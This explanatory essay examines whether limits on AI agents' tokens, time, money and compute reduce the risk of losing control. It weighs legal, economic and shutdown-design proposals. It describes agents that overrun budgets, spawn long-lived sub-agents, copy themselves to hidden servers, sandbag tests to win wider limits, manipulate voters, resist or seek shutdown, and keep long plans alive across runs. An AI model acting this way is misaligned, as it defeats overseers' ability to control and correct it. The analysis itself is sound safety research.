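# Do limits on AI agents' resources reduce the risk of losing control of them?

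## What it means to bound an agent's resources

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Every action uses computing power, money and time, and a resource limit is a ceiling on that use. People usually set limits to control costs, but some people who work on AI safety want them as a way for humans to stay in control of agents whose goals nobody can verify. Researchers disagree about whether limits make losing control less likely, partly because "limit" can mean several different things.

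A company might use an agent to look up the addresses of 20 suppliers on the web and correct the company's records. The company limits the agent to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), 50 tool calls, 5 dollars and one hour. The agent works in a loop like the one Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes for its own agents. The model evaluates the request, calls a tool, receives the result, and repeats these steps until the task is complete.

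Each limit interrupts the loop at a different point. When the tokens run out, the program that runs the agent stops sending requests to the model, so the model cannot choose another action. When the tool calls run out, the model can still report which addresses it has checked, but it cannot open another page or change another record. When spending reaches 5 dollars, the platform stops or pauses the session, and a person decides whether to add money. The one-hour limit includes time the agent spends waiting for slow websites, and when the hour ends, the operator's system stops the program, possibly halfway through changing a record.

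Some products already have such settings. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation of a tool for running agents, includes an example with the same limit of 100,000 tokens, along with limits of half a dollar and ten minutes. A run that exceeds any of these limits stops with a message naming the one it exceeded. If the operator leaves out a limit, the agent's use of that resource is unlimited, and by default there is no budget at all.

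The supplier agent would probably run out of tokens first. Each request to the model includes the history of the job so far, so the model reprocesses the earlier steps every time. Suppose each step consists of one tool call and adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The first request then uses 1,000 tokens, the second uses 2,000, and *n* steps use 500*n*(*n*+1) in total. Thirteen steps use 91,000 tokens, and the fourteenth brings the total to 105,000, past the limit, so the agent stops with more than 35 of its 50 tool calls unused.

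### The kinds of limit

Tokens are a rough measure of the computing power a model uses, since it does more computation when it processes more text. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models writing engineering software, limited its agents to two hours and 2 million tokens per trial, counting input and output across all calls. One of its set-ups also capped spending at 75 dollars per task, but the cap never stopped a run. A cap that high is meant to stop runs that go wrong without affecting ordinary work.

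Limits on time and tool calls often come in layers. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, allows 2,100 seconds for a whole run and 120 seconds for any one tool. Requests pass through a gateway, a program between the agent and the outside services, which permits at most 100 calls to the model and 400 to tools. The design also reserves a tenth of the token budget for recovery and allows three attempts at it.

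Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes software for running such tests. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that limits on time, tokens, cost or conversation length are useful because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of finishing. UK AISI's *inspect ai.util* counts "turns", each of which is one generation by the model, and lets testers put one limit inside another, so a job limited to 50 turns might contain a sub-task limited to ten.

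A limit on an agent's resources also has to account for sub-agents, the helpers it starts to do part of its work. If each helper gets its own 100,000 tokens, an agent that may start ten of them has a million tokens on top of its own budget. A shared budget prevents this. In one set-up in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, an agent that wrote code and another that tested it shared the same token budget and the same two hours, although each had its own allowance of 200 steps. Docker likewise offers a single limit on all agents' combined use. But sharing a budget doesn't ensure that helpers stop when the job is over. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent may start child agents that outlive it, each pursuing its own goal. A limit on sub-agents therefore has to cover how long they last as well as how many there are.

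All of these limits apply to a running agent. A cap on training compute instead limits the calculations used to make a model, with the aim of keeping its ability below some level. A limit on a running agent restricts how much an existing model does in one job, whatever its ability. Proposals can combine the two by capping both training compute and the speed of the finished system. Their effects also overlap. The Decoder reported in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* that agents' success rates rose with their token budgets, more for newer models than for older ones. To that extent, limiting an agent's budget also limits its ability.

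### Hard limits, soft limits and ways of stopping

Something outside the agent enforces a hard limit, so the limit holds whether or not the agent cooperates. A soft limit is one the operator tells the agent about and expects it to respect.

Anthropic offers both advisory and enforced limits. Under its *Task budgets*, the model regulates its own token use and, as the budget runs low, wraps up its work and summarises what it has found. A cut-off might instead interrupt it in the middle of an action. OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach AI models, describes a task budget as an advisory countdown shown to the model, with no enforced cap. The enforced limit is a ceiling on what a session may spend. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, explains that Anthropic's platform adds up the token cost of every thread in the session and pauses the session at the ceiling, which the operator can then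 raise, lower or remove. In Avilla's example, a coding agent without a ceiling can keep retrying an unreliable test until morning.

An operator can use both at once. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap software. It gave an agent two functions for checking its budgets for time and for calls to AI models, and warned it that the surrounding program would stop when either ran out. The agent could plan its work to fit these limits, but was not supposed to be able to change them.

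Foster makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. A "limit" is imposed from outside, and the operating system kills a program that exceeds it, whatever the program was trying to do. A "budget" is a constraint that the agent has to reason about, and it can cover money, time, tokens or even the probability of an irreversible error. Foster objects that limits act late, since the agent may have used a great deal or done something irreversible by the time the system kills the program. Foster therefore wants enforcement that predicts use and intervenes before that happens.

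Even a simple spending limit can be exceeded if costs are counted late. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, includes a test of a gateway that receives the price of a call only when the call returns. The gateway cannot block the call that exceeds the budget, only the next one, and the average overspend in the test equalled the cost of that one call. Under a $5 limit, for example, an agent that had spent $4.95 could make another 20-cent call and finish at $5.15. The error is small for money, but a limit on actions that allowed one too many could matter much more, depending on the action.

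Setting a limit also requires choosing what happens when the agent reaches it. A kill switch halts an agent or model at once, while gradual shutdown withdraws permissions, resources or running time in steps, with review along the way. *SPOQ* (2026), a method for running teams of coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. For the supplier agent, the warning would come at 80,000 tokens. If nobody reads it, the agent is slowed and then halted without review. In a fuller version of gradual shutdown, the company would first remove the agent's permission to change records but still let it read them, and would check the work done so far before deciding whether the agent should continue.

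### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

In one of the case studies in *SPOQ*, a runaway agent used about 15 dollars' worth of tokens before anyone noticed. The paper estimates that such failures could cost over 100 dollars an hour with ten or more agents running in parallel. Loss of control is far worse than this. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that its operator can still stop by closing a window does not meet that definition, however badly it behaves.

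A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society, such as mass death or the collapse of the food or power supply. An agent is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. A misaligned agent may be too weak to cause a loss of control, and people can lose control even if no agent is misaligned.

That last possibility is the basis of Gruetzemacher's taxonomy. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, such as a power-seeking agent that its developers failed to align. In accidental loss of control, no system is trying to take over, but agents may interact faster than people can supervise them, or compete automatically for energy or money until they have drained critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher also counts the case in which people depend on AI for so long that they can no longer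 agree to switch it off.

Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries, because an adversary adapts, unlike a runaway process. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that operators set up in advance and can quickly reset. They are modelled on the rule that halts American stock trading during a steep fall and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. Inside a single organisation, circuit breakers include kill switches, compulsory human checkpoints and rate limiters on autonomous decisions. Rate limiters are a form of resource limit. If a circuit breaker fails, the system should disconnect. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which people deliberately authorise one step at a time and keep each in force until they have verified that the threat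 is over. The steps run from closer monitoring, through cutting off networks and computing, to shutting down power supplies, which would do catastrophic harm to the public.

Withdrawing resources thus appears on both sides of the taxonomy, but I would not expect it to do equal work on both.

A resource limit is almost enough on its own to contain a runaway loop, because the loop doesn't try to get more resources. Cutting off an adversarial system's computing works only while the system depends on machines that the authorities can identify and reach, and Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated one may already have spread to consumer devices. Limits don't prevent every accidental loss of control either, since a society could gradually come to depend on AI through millions of small jobs, each within its budget. The taxonomy is based on reasoning and analogy, not tests, and Gruetzemacher accepts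 that real incidents may be both accidental and adversarial. Still, it gives a reason to be cautious about evidence, because a limit's success against runaway loops doesn't show that it would stop an agent trying to defeat it.

### From stunting to budgets

The idea of limiting an AI's resources is older than today's agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided ways of controlling a highly capable AI into those that shape its motivations and those that limit what it can do. One way to limit what it can do, which he called stunting, is to run the AI on slow hardware or hardware with little memory, or to restrict the information it receives. Bostrom warned that an AI stunted too little might still work out how to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much would be no more useful than ordinary software. He saw hardware limits as a supporting measure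 during development, when they could slow an AI's growth and let its developers test it at several levels of ability.

*Superintelligence 13*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, argued that stunting and similar methods seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer's AI could then overtake the restrained one. It added that this might be too pessimistic, since a restrained AI could still help people reach a more stable situation.

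In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed specific limits to make an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human abilities, no more capable than an average person. They would cap its operations per second at the human level, for which they cited an upper estimate of 10<sup>17</sup>, and restrict its working memory and storage. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the system could then keep a permanent offline copy of Wikipedia. They also suggested adding delays so that it would process a complex image no faster than a person does.

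They did not think the caps were enough. An AI might use its operations more efficiently than a brain does, or it might "just buy computing power online". The design therefore also assumed software restrictions, including a ban on the AI rewriting its own code, which they conceded might be very difficult to enforce. They also conceded that a system under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent at all. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) repeated both the hardware caps and the warning that they are not enough on their own.

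The storage figure is out of date. A model with ten billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. These early proposals tried to limit how capable an AI could be, whereas an operator who now gives an agent 100,000 tokens and an hour takes the model's ability as given and limits how much of it the agent can use on one job.

Critics mainly object that a capable agent will get around its limits, for instance by finding money or computing power elsewhere, and that limits don't change a misaligned agent's goals. Those include instrumental goals, such as acquiring money and computing power, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve many other goals. Supporters reply that limits are most useful when nobody can verify an agent's goals. The two sides disagree about whether a smaller budget reduces the risk, whether anyone can enforce limits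 from outside the agent, and whether the people who run agents will keep the limits once they become expensive.

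## The case for controlling agents through their resources

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, turn the critics' point about instrumental goals into an argument for a means of control. If an agent can achieve nothing without resources, the people who hold those resources have a say in what it does. Arbel and Salib are law professors and Goldstein is a philosopher, and they call their claim the resource constraint thesis. The argument runs as follows:

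1. An agent that pursues a goal needs resources to reach it, whatever the goal is. At the very least it needs computing power, because it cannot run without it.
2. Whoever controls those resources can make the goal easier or harder to reach.
3. A capable agent takes this into account and avoids actions that would cost it the resources.
4. So whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over its actions, and this leverage does not depend on knowing the agent's goals.

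AI agents need resources to carry out their tasks. An agent that runs a vending machine needs stock, and one that looks for new drugs needs laboratory time. Arbel and colleagues also count permissions as resources, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery. Computing power is a special case because it affects how much an agent can think. With more of it, an agent can run more copies of itself, reason for longer and keep more in memory.

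The third step is more contested, because fines and prison work on people partly through fear, and software may feel none. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't need fear, only the ability to recognise that it will fail at its task without resources. They add that agents already adjust to constraints, for example by moving a job to the cloud when the local hardware is slow. They also built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and see how language models respond, but they report no figures from it in the article.

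Control over resources can work in two ways, which the argument does not distinguish. Cutting off an agent's resources stops it even if it didn't foresee the cut, as when the supplier agent runs out of tokens. Threatening to cut them off works only if the agent foresees the cut and wants something it would need those resources to get.

Suppose an agent's future budget would advance its goal by an amount *V*, and a forbidden action would advance it by *G*. If humans catch the action with probability *p* and then withdraw the budget, the agent does better to behave when *p* × *V* is greater than *G*. With *V* at 100 and *p* at 0.5, the threat of losing the budget deters any forbidden action worth less than 50. Humans can raise *V* by promising a larger budget later, and *p* by monitoring more closely, without knowing the agent's goal. But they can't tell whether they have raised them enough,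 because *G* depends on what the agent wants. And an agent that cares only about finishing today's job loses nothing when someone cancels tomorrow's budget. The fourth step is therefore slightly too strong. People can have leverage over an agent without knowing its goals, but they need some idea of those goals to judge whether the leverage is sufficient.

Economic theory gives the general approach some independent support. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how the human brain makes choices. They likewise assume that the person in charge of an AI agent doesn't know what it prefers or what it can do. That person decides which actions to allow or reward, and the agent then does whatever best serves its preferences. These preferences need not be feelings or desires and may just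 be a shorthand for consistent behaviour, but the behaviour must be consistent for rewards to influence it.

### Companies that AIs run and humans own

A threat to take away an agent's resources also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, no matter which, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings so no court can seize them. AI agents can be in either position. Twenty copies of a model might each have their own goal, or they might share one, in which case cutting a single copy's budget barely matters to the rest.

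The law could instead punish the person who started the agent, and Arbel and colleagues want it to do so where that person could have prevented the harm. They compare the remaining cases to a murder committed by an employee of a large shop. The shop may deserve some blame, but a legal system that could punish only the shop would do little to deter the employee. People who use agents are in a similar position to the shop, because they can't check every decision without losing the benefit of delegating.

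One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A manager agent would hold a secret digital key, and an act would legally count as the company's only if it was signed with that key or with a limited credential derived from it. The manager might give one helper a credential to inspect a network without changing anything, and another a credential to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the credential against a public register before dealing with the agent. Nobody would have to settle whether two copies of a model are the same agent, because the register would show which company acted and which human owns it.

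The company's survival depends on its assets. If it trades well, its agents can buy more stock and computing power. If it injures someone, a court orders it to pay damages, which leaves the agents with less money. When the money runs out, they can't pay for computing, so they stop running.

Arbel and colleagues expect this pressure to sort agents into groups with common goals. Suppose one copy of a model has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it has reason to let the other research taxi prices but not spend the travel budget. If a manager mistakenly shares full control with a rival, both would race to spend the company's assets until the company fails. The surviving companies would then be those whose agents share goals, and a court could deter them as it deters an ordinary firm.

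This is a prediction about how a market would develop, and it depends on agents being stable enough to learn from the threat. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a self-published critique, accepts that existing law cannot identify AI wrongdoers but rejects the proposed remedy because it treats agents as persistent entities whose capacity for intention stays at a fixed, classifiable level. Arbel and colleagues have a partial answer, since a company can persist while the agents inside it are replaced. But a fine deters only if the agents running the company next month still want what the money would have bought. If a new prompt or a new model has changed their goals, seizing the assets still limits what the company can do, but the threat of seizure may not have influenced any agent's behavior.

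There is also no limit on how large a successful A-corp can grow, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the worry that AIs might come to control much of the economy this way. They reply that AI will generate wealth for somebody in any case, and that governments could tax these companies, keep them out of critical sectors or tie their permitted size to their record of trustworthiness. The last option would be a resource limit that rises with good behaviour.

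One problem with the rewards is that the human owner could take all the profits and close the company, so its agents would gain nothing by behaving well. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might sensibly pay the agents a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's assets on their own goals. If an agent is misaligned, the owner would be funding a goal nobody wanted it to have, in the hope that a small, visible allowance will keep it cooperative.

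The thesis may apply most strongly to an agent that copies itself to a hidden server, which developers worry about because they couldn't control the copy. Arbel and colleagues compare a stored copy of a model to DNA in a test tube, which does nothing until someone supplies what it needs to live. The copy needs computing power, and sellers would rather deal with a registered company they can sue than with an anonymous program that has no bank account. Arbel and colleagues don't expect that preference to be enough by itself, because the copy would need only one willing seller, and some sellers would welcome anonymous customers while others would avoid asking questions. They therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check that they have.

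Arbel and colleagues published the article in March 2026. By June, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), their short restatement of the proposal, described it as no longer hypothetical and noted that agents already move money and even run a café. The café shows that agents can manage a budget, but its ordinary trading is little evidence of whether the prospect of losing that budget would make an agent obey the law.

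### Letting the people affected set the budget

Under the A-corp proposal, an agent's budget depends mainly on how well its company does in the market. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) would instead let the people an agent affects decide whether it runs and how much computing power it gets. They separate the problem of giving an agent the right goals from the question of who may operate a finished agent, for how long, on what scale and at whose risk.

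Suppose a town wants an agent to allocate electricity between neighbourhoods, a use that Chandra and colleagues rate as a strong fit for their scheme. In each time period, residents who want the agent to run contribute to one fund and those who want it stopped contribute to another. They pay in a special currency that only verified humans hold, so the agent can't buy votes for itself directly.

The scheme doesn't simply compare the two totals. For each side, it takes the square root of every contribution, adds the roots together and squares the result:

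*S* = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + √*c*<sub>n</sub>)²

Chandra and colleagues borrow this formula from quadratic funding, a method of funding public projects that favors those with many contributors. In their example, five backers give 4 each and one objector gives 36. The square root of each backer's contribution is 2, so the five roots add up to 10, and 10 squared is 100. The objector's total stays at 36, because squaring the root of a single contribution returns the original amount. The backers win by 100 to 36, although they gave only 20 in total.

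The formula gives more weight to the number of backers than to the amount they contribute. If every backer doubles their contribution, the backers' support doubles, but if twice as many people each give the original amount, it quadruples. A single objector would have to give 100 to match those five backers.

A winning agent must meet three more conditions to run. Its backers' support must reach a quorum, so that a handful of people can't authorise it while everyone else ignores the vote. It must pass an outside safety check. Support must also exceed opposition by a set margin, which is higher for starting an agent than for letting a running one continue.

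If the agent passes, it receives a computing budget for the next period. The budget rises with the gap between support and opposition, up to a fixed safety ceiling. The table shows the town's agent over four periods. The contributions in the first row come from Chandra and colleagues' example. The rest of the table is based on these assumptions: a starting margin of 50, a continuing margin of 20, a quorum of 30, a rate of 10,000 tokens per point of net support, and a ceiling of 500,000 tokens.

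| Period | Backers giving 4 each | Support | Opposition | Net support | Decision | Budget in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 36 | 64 | Starts | 500,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 36 | 28 | Continues | 280,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 36 | 0 | Stops | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 36 | 28 | Stays stopped | 0 |

In the first period, net support of 64 would earn 640,000 tokens, but the ceiling limits the budget to 500,000. The second and fourth periods have identical contributions, but the agent runs only in the second, because it was already running when that period began. Chandra and colleagues describe the gap between the margins as tilted towards safety, since an agent needs comfortable support to start and small changes in opinion don't switch it on and off. But the gap also protects an agent that is already running, so in the second period the town keeps an agent that it would not have agreed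 to start.

The margins must also provide enough tokens for the task. At the continuing margin of 20, the agent would get 200,000 tokens. If it needs at least 250,000 to do anything useful, the town could authorise an agent that can't do its work. Chandra and colleagues prove that the scheme avoids this only if the budget at the lowest passing margin covers the agent's minimum needs. A town could raise that margin or make each point of support worth more tokens, perhaps with computing donated by a foundation or public body.

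The authorisation is a compute licence, a signed permission that the chip checks before it runs the model. It expires at the end of the period, and the agent stops unless people renew it, so nobody has to act to stop the agent. Misconduct now can also lose the agent its next renewal. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), a theory paper, makes the general point that future authorisation can reward or discipline what an agent does now. In the earlier arithmetic, each renewal gives the agent another *V* to lose. But this deters misconduct only if the town notices it before voting, and Chandra and colleagues say their main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate the people who vote on its renewal.

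Because the formula favors many small contributions over one large one, a person can gain influence by posing as several people. If the objector split the same 36 among four false identities giving 9 each, the roots would add up to 12 and the opposition would come to 144, enough to stop the agent. The scheme therefore depends on reliable proof that each contributor is a different human. Chandra and colleagues assume such proof and leave the means of providing it to others. They also expect another system to handle collusion between real people.

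Chandra and colleagues present the example as broad support beating concentrated wealth. But an objector may give 36 because the agent would do them great harm, and the formula treats that objector the same as a rich one with a mild dislike. If contributions reflect what the agent is worth to each person, the five backers gain 20 between them and the objector loses 36, so the agent runs even though it does more harm than good by the residents' own estimates. They prove that this can happen, and they acknowledge that willingness to pay is not the same as welfare. A town might still prefer the scheme to a market in which the largest payer wins, but it would need some other protection for a small group that bears most of the harm.

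The refunds also affect people's incentives. If the agent isn't authorised, everyone gets their contribution back with a bonus, which is larger for those who contributed early. The bonus must be small enough that backers still want the agent to run. Someone who values the agent at 5 and contributes 4 gains 1 if it runs, so a bonus of 2 would make them prefer that it didn't. Chandra and colleagues prevent this by requiring that a backer's contribution and bonus together never exceed the agent's value to them. Objectors need no such condition, because they always prefer the agent to stop.

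Chandra and colleagues prove from these rules that the agent starts exactly when its support, measured by the formula, clears the quorum and the starting margin. The proof assumes that everyone knows how much the agent is worth to everyone else, and it excludes outcomes in which nobody contributes. One step also seems to conflict with the paper's payoff formula, which charges objectors for their contributions when the agent runs. The proof treats an objector who couldn't have changed the result as no worse off for having paid. The paper contains no field test, so it doesn't show how many residents would contribute or whether they would understand what they were voting on.

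### The company's bond

The company that runs the agent, which Chandra and colleagues call the deployer, has little reason to volunteer for a scheme that lets outsiders stop its product. They suggest that a regulator might require the scheme for some uses, as regulators require independent safety boards for clinical trials. A cooperative or scientific consortium might also choose the scheme, because the people affected are its own members. To make the scheme acceptable to companies, Chandra and colleagues propose offering them limited liability.

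The deployer sets aside a bond before each period. If an adjudicator finds that the agent caused harm, the deployer forfeits the bond to the objectors who were harmed. In return, the deployer owes nothing more if the agent stayed within its authorised limits. If the agent exceeded them, the deployer's liability has no cap.

Suppose the bond is 1 million dollars and an authorised agent does 10 million dollars' worth of damage. The deployer loses 1 million and the victims bear the other 9 million. If the chance of such an accident is 1% per period, the expected harm is 100,000 dollars per period, but the deployer's expected cost is only 10,000. The bond gives the deployer some reason to be careful, and a large one signals confidence in the agent, but the incentive weakens as the possible harm grows beyond the bond. The bond also compensates only people who contributed to the fund for stopping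 the agent, so a resident who trusted the agent or never heard of the vote would get nothing.

Someone must also decide whether harm occurred. A chip can record which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether the result hurt anyone. Chandra and colleagues would leave that decision to an audit or a court-like process with a right of appeal, and they consider it the part of the scheme that depends most on trust. The bond couldn't work without that verdict, but the vote and the budget could, so the scheme could still limit an agent when people disagree about the damage.

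Capped liability is worth having only if companies outside the scheme face serious liability. Chandra and colleagues accept that the cap would attract nobody where the law seldom holds companies liable, and that only cooperatives and similar groups would then have reason to join without a mandate.

### What is left to guard against catastrophe

Chandra and colleagues limit their scheme to agents whose effects people can reverse and whose potential for harm grows with the computing they use. The scheme also requires an identifiable affected community and a credible way to tell afterwards whether things went well. Besides electricity allocation, they consider it well suited to shared scientific computing and the maintenance of open-source software. They exclude weapons altogether and consider general-purpose chatbots a poor fit, partly because the worst outcomes could be catastrophic and partly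 because the harm chatbots do isn't proportional to the computing they use.

They deliberately leave catastrophic and irreversible harm out of scope. A refund or a vote next month can't undo such harm, and no company could post a bond large enough to pay for it. They concede that even with milder harms, an agent may do something irreversible before anyone can halt it.

So the safety ceiling and the outside safety check provide nearly all of the protection against catastrophe, and the voting, the bond and the renewals add little. Contributions cannot raise the ceiling, and no amount of support can authorise an agent that fails the check. These rules are sensible, but the scheme does not include a way to set the ceiling. It gives no reason, for example, why the town's limit should be 500,000 tokens and not 50,000 or 5 million. Chandra and colleagues leave that figure to evaluations and to "red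 lines", boundaries that people have agreed an AI must not cross. To argue that budgets can prevent a catastrophe, a supporter therefore has to show that evaluators can find a safe ceiling, which *Resourced Authority* does not try to do.

The A-corp proposal has a similar gap, because its sanctions come after the harm, when a court seizes the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues consider an agent that might behave well until it is powerful enough to turn on people, and concede that their proposal cannot solve the whole problem. They argue that legal companies would keep an agent's wealth where the state can see and confiscate it, and that an agent that prospers under the law has less to gain by breaking it. Other A-corps, which profit from an orderly economy, would also have reason to oppose a rebellious one.

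These considerations could deter an agent that expects to fail, but they apply much less to one that expects to succeed, because success would put its resources beyond the reach of any court. In the earlier arithmetic, *p* falls towards zero while *G* becomes very large, and a promise of future income can't offset this. Other A-corps might still intervene, but only if they could act in time and would not do better by joining in.

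Incentives might also make it hard for evaluators to set the ceiling. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, a developer tests an agent and then decides which actions to permit. A capable agent can do badly on purpose, but a weak one can't fake ability. If the more capable agents are also better aligned, testing works well, because they show what they can do to get wider permissions and the weaker agents can't imitate them. If the more capable agents are worse aligned, they pretend to be weak, because the developer would want to restrict them. Bergemann and colleagues show that the developer then can't use the tests to tell agents apart, and can do no better than offer every agent the same set of permitted actions.

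Their model is deliberately simple and deals with permitted actions rather than amounts of computing, but the same reasoning seems to apply to Chandra and colleagues' ceiling. An evaluator who sets lower ceilings for more dangerous agents gives those agents a reason to hide what they can do. If they succeed, the evaluator has to set one ceiling for all agents, which will be too high for the dangerous ones or needlessly low for the rest.

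## The case for time limits and gradual shutdown

Even if evaluators can't tell which agents are dangerous, an operator can let every agent run for only a short time. Under shutdown by default, an agent stops after a fixed period unless a human renews it. Chandra and colleagues' expiring licence works this way, but a company can do much the same with an ordinary timer. It could run the supplier agent for an hour, check the records the agent changed, and decide whether to give it another hour.

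An agent on a timer stops even if its operator is asleep or unaware of a problem. The operator can also set shorter limits for riskier agents, perhaps a day for one that only reads documents and ten minutes for one that moves money.

Shorter renewal periods require more human attention. If a company renews a hundred agents every hour, its staff make 2,400 decisions a day, which takes 200 hours at five minutes each. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that people who face repeated approval requests end up approving them by reflex. They suggest a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to test whether reviewers catch them.

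A company could save labour by having people renew a main agent every few days and letting that agent renew its short-lived helpers. But people would then depend on the main agent to stop a helper that misbehaves.

### Why a short-term agent might not resist

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley 2024, *The Shutdown Problem*). One answer is to give the agent a goal with a time limit. An agent that only cares about fetching coffee today loses nothing if someone shuts it down tomorrow.

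Suppose an agent values each minute of useful work equally and could spend 12 minutes making itself safe from shutdown. Assume that any shutdown would come at the start and prevent all of its work. If the agent's goal covers one hour, protecting itself leaves 48 minutes for work, so doing this is worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance of shutdown is above 20%. If its goal covers ten years, the same 12 minutes are worthwhile when the chance is above about one in 440,000. A plan to seize power that takes a week to produce results is useless to the one-hour agent, however likely the plan is to succeed.

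A designer could strengthen this effect by writing the deadline into the agent's goal. Suppose the best and worst possible results for an hour's work differ by 60 points, and the agent loses 6,000 points if it is still running when the hour ends. Compared with a plan that is certain to stop in time, a plan that might overrun can gain the agent at most 60 points. A 1% chance of overrunning loses it 60 points on average, so an agent that maximises its expected score will accept no more than that chance. More generally, if the penalty is *C* times the difference between the best and worst results, the agent will accept at most a 1/*C* chance of overrunning.

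The deadline arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has no human decision to influence. That also means nobody can use the design to stop the agent early, and the agent may still resist being stopped during its hour. The calculation assumes that some plan is certain to stop in time. A real agent might doubt that its clock is right or that it has fully shut down, and a huge penalty would then give it a reason to take precautions, such as starting a second agent to make sure the first is off.

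The supplier agent's one-hour limit does none of this, because stopping an agent after an hour doesn't make its goals short-term. The model might have picked up in training a goal that takes months to achieve. It could work toward that goal over many one-hour runs, leaving notes or files for the next run. Training a model only on short tasks might make long-term goals less likely, but the model could still behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on.

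Even an agent with only short-term goals could serve long-term ones. Another agent might offer to help with today's task in exchange for something that will be useful to that other agent next year, and the short-term agent would have no reason to refuse. It would also have no reason to set deadlines for any agents it creates. And if its task is to imitate people, it will also imitate their long-term planning.

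A timer limits how much an agent can do before someone looks at its work. Whether it also breaks up long plans depends on what the agent keeps from one period to the next. If the agent starts each period by reading its own notes, a plan can survive any number of shutdowns. The operator could instead start the agent from a record that a person has approved, but the agent would then have to relearn whatever the record left out.

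### The shutdown problem

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, doesn't pose this problem because it doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't prevent it anyway. A more capable agent could interfere with the button or with the people who press it.

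In Thornley's model, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. Suppose the chances of a press are 50%, 10% and 90%, respectively. Thornley's proofs don't require an agent to score outcomes, but scores make the difficulty easier to see.

| Value of staying on | Value of shutdown | Prevent | Leave alone | Cause | What the agent does |
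|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 1 | Resists shutdown |
| 10 | 12 | 10.2 | 11 | 11.8 | Seeks shutdown |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Has no reason to interfere |
| 11 | 10 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 10.1 | Resists shutdown |

In the second row, a designer rewards the agent for shutting down so that it won't resist. The reward is too large, so the agent tries to get someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving. In the third row, the two values match exactly. But this balance is fragile, and in the last row one more point's worth of work makes the agent resist again.

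Thornley generalizes the problem with three theorems. First, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will try to get it pressed. This assumes, among other things, that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices, and that its preference between two prospects doesn't change when other options become available. Second, an agent that distinguishes outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these two preferences. Third, a patient agent will give up some of what it wants now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

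The third theorem shows that an agent with short-term goals has less reason to interfere with a later shutdown. The same impatience makes it a poor choice to manage a project that lasts a year.

To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer has to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. On a first look, Thornley found no condition that was clearly both feasible and helpful to violate. In a post also called *The shutdown problem*, he proposes incomplete preferences as the solution. The agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Among two-hour runs, it would rather correct 31 records than 30, so it would still have a reason to work well. But it would have no preference between correcting 10 records in one hour and 30 in two.

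Here, raising the two-hour total to 31 would still not make the agent prefer the longer run, so it would give up nothing to prolong or shorten its run. This differs from the exact balance in the third row of the table, where one extra record would create a preference.

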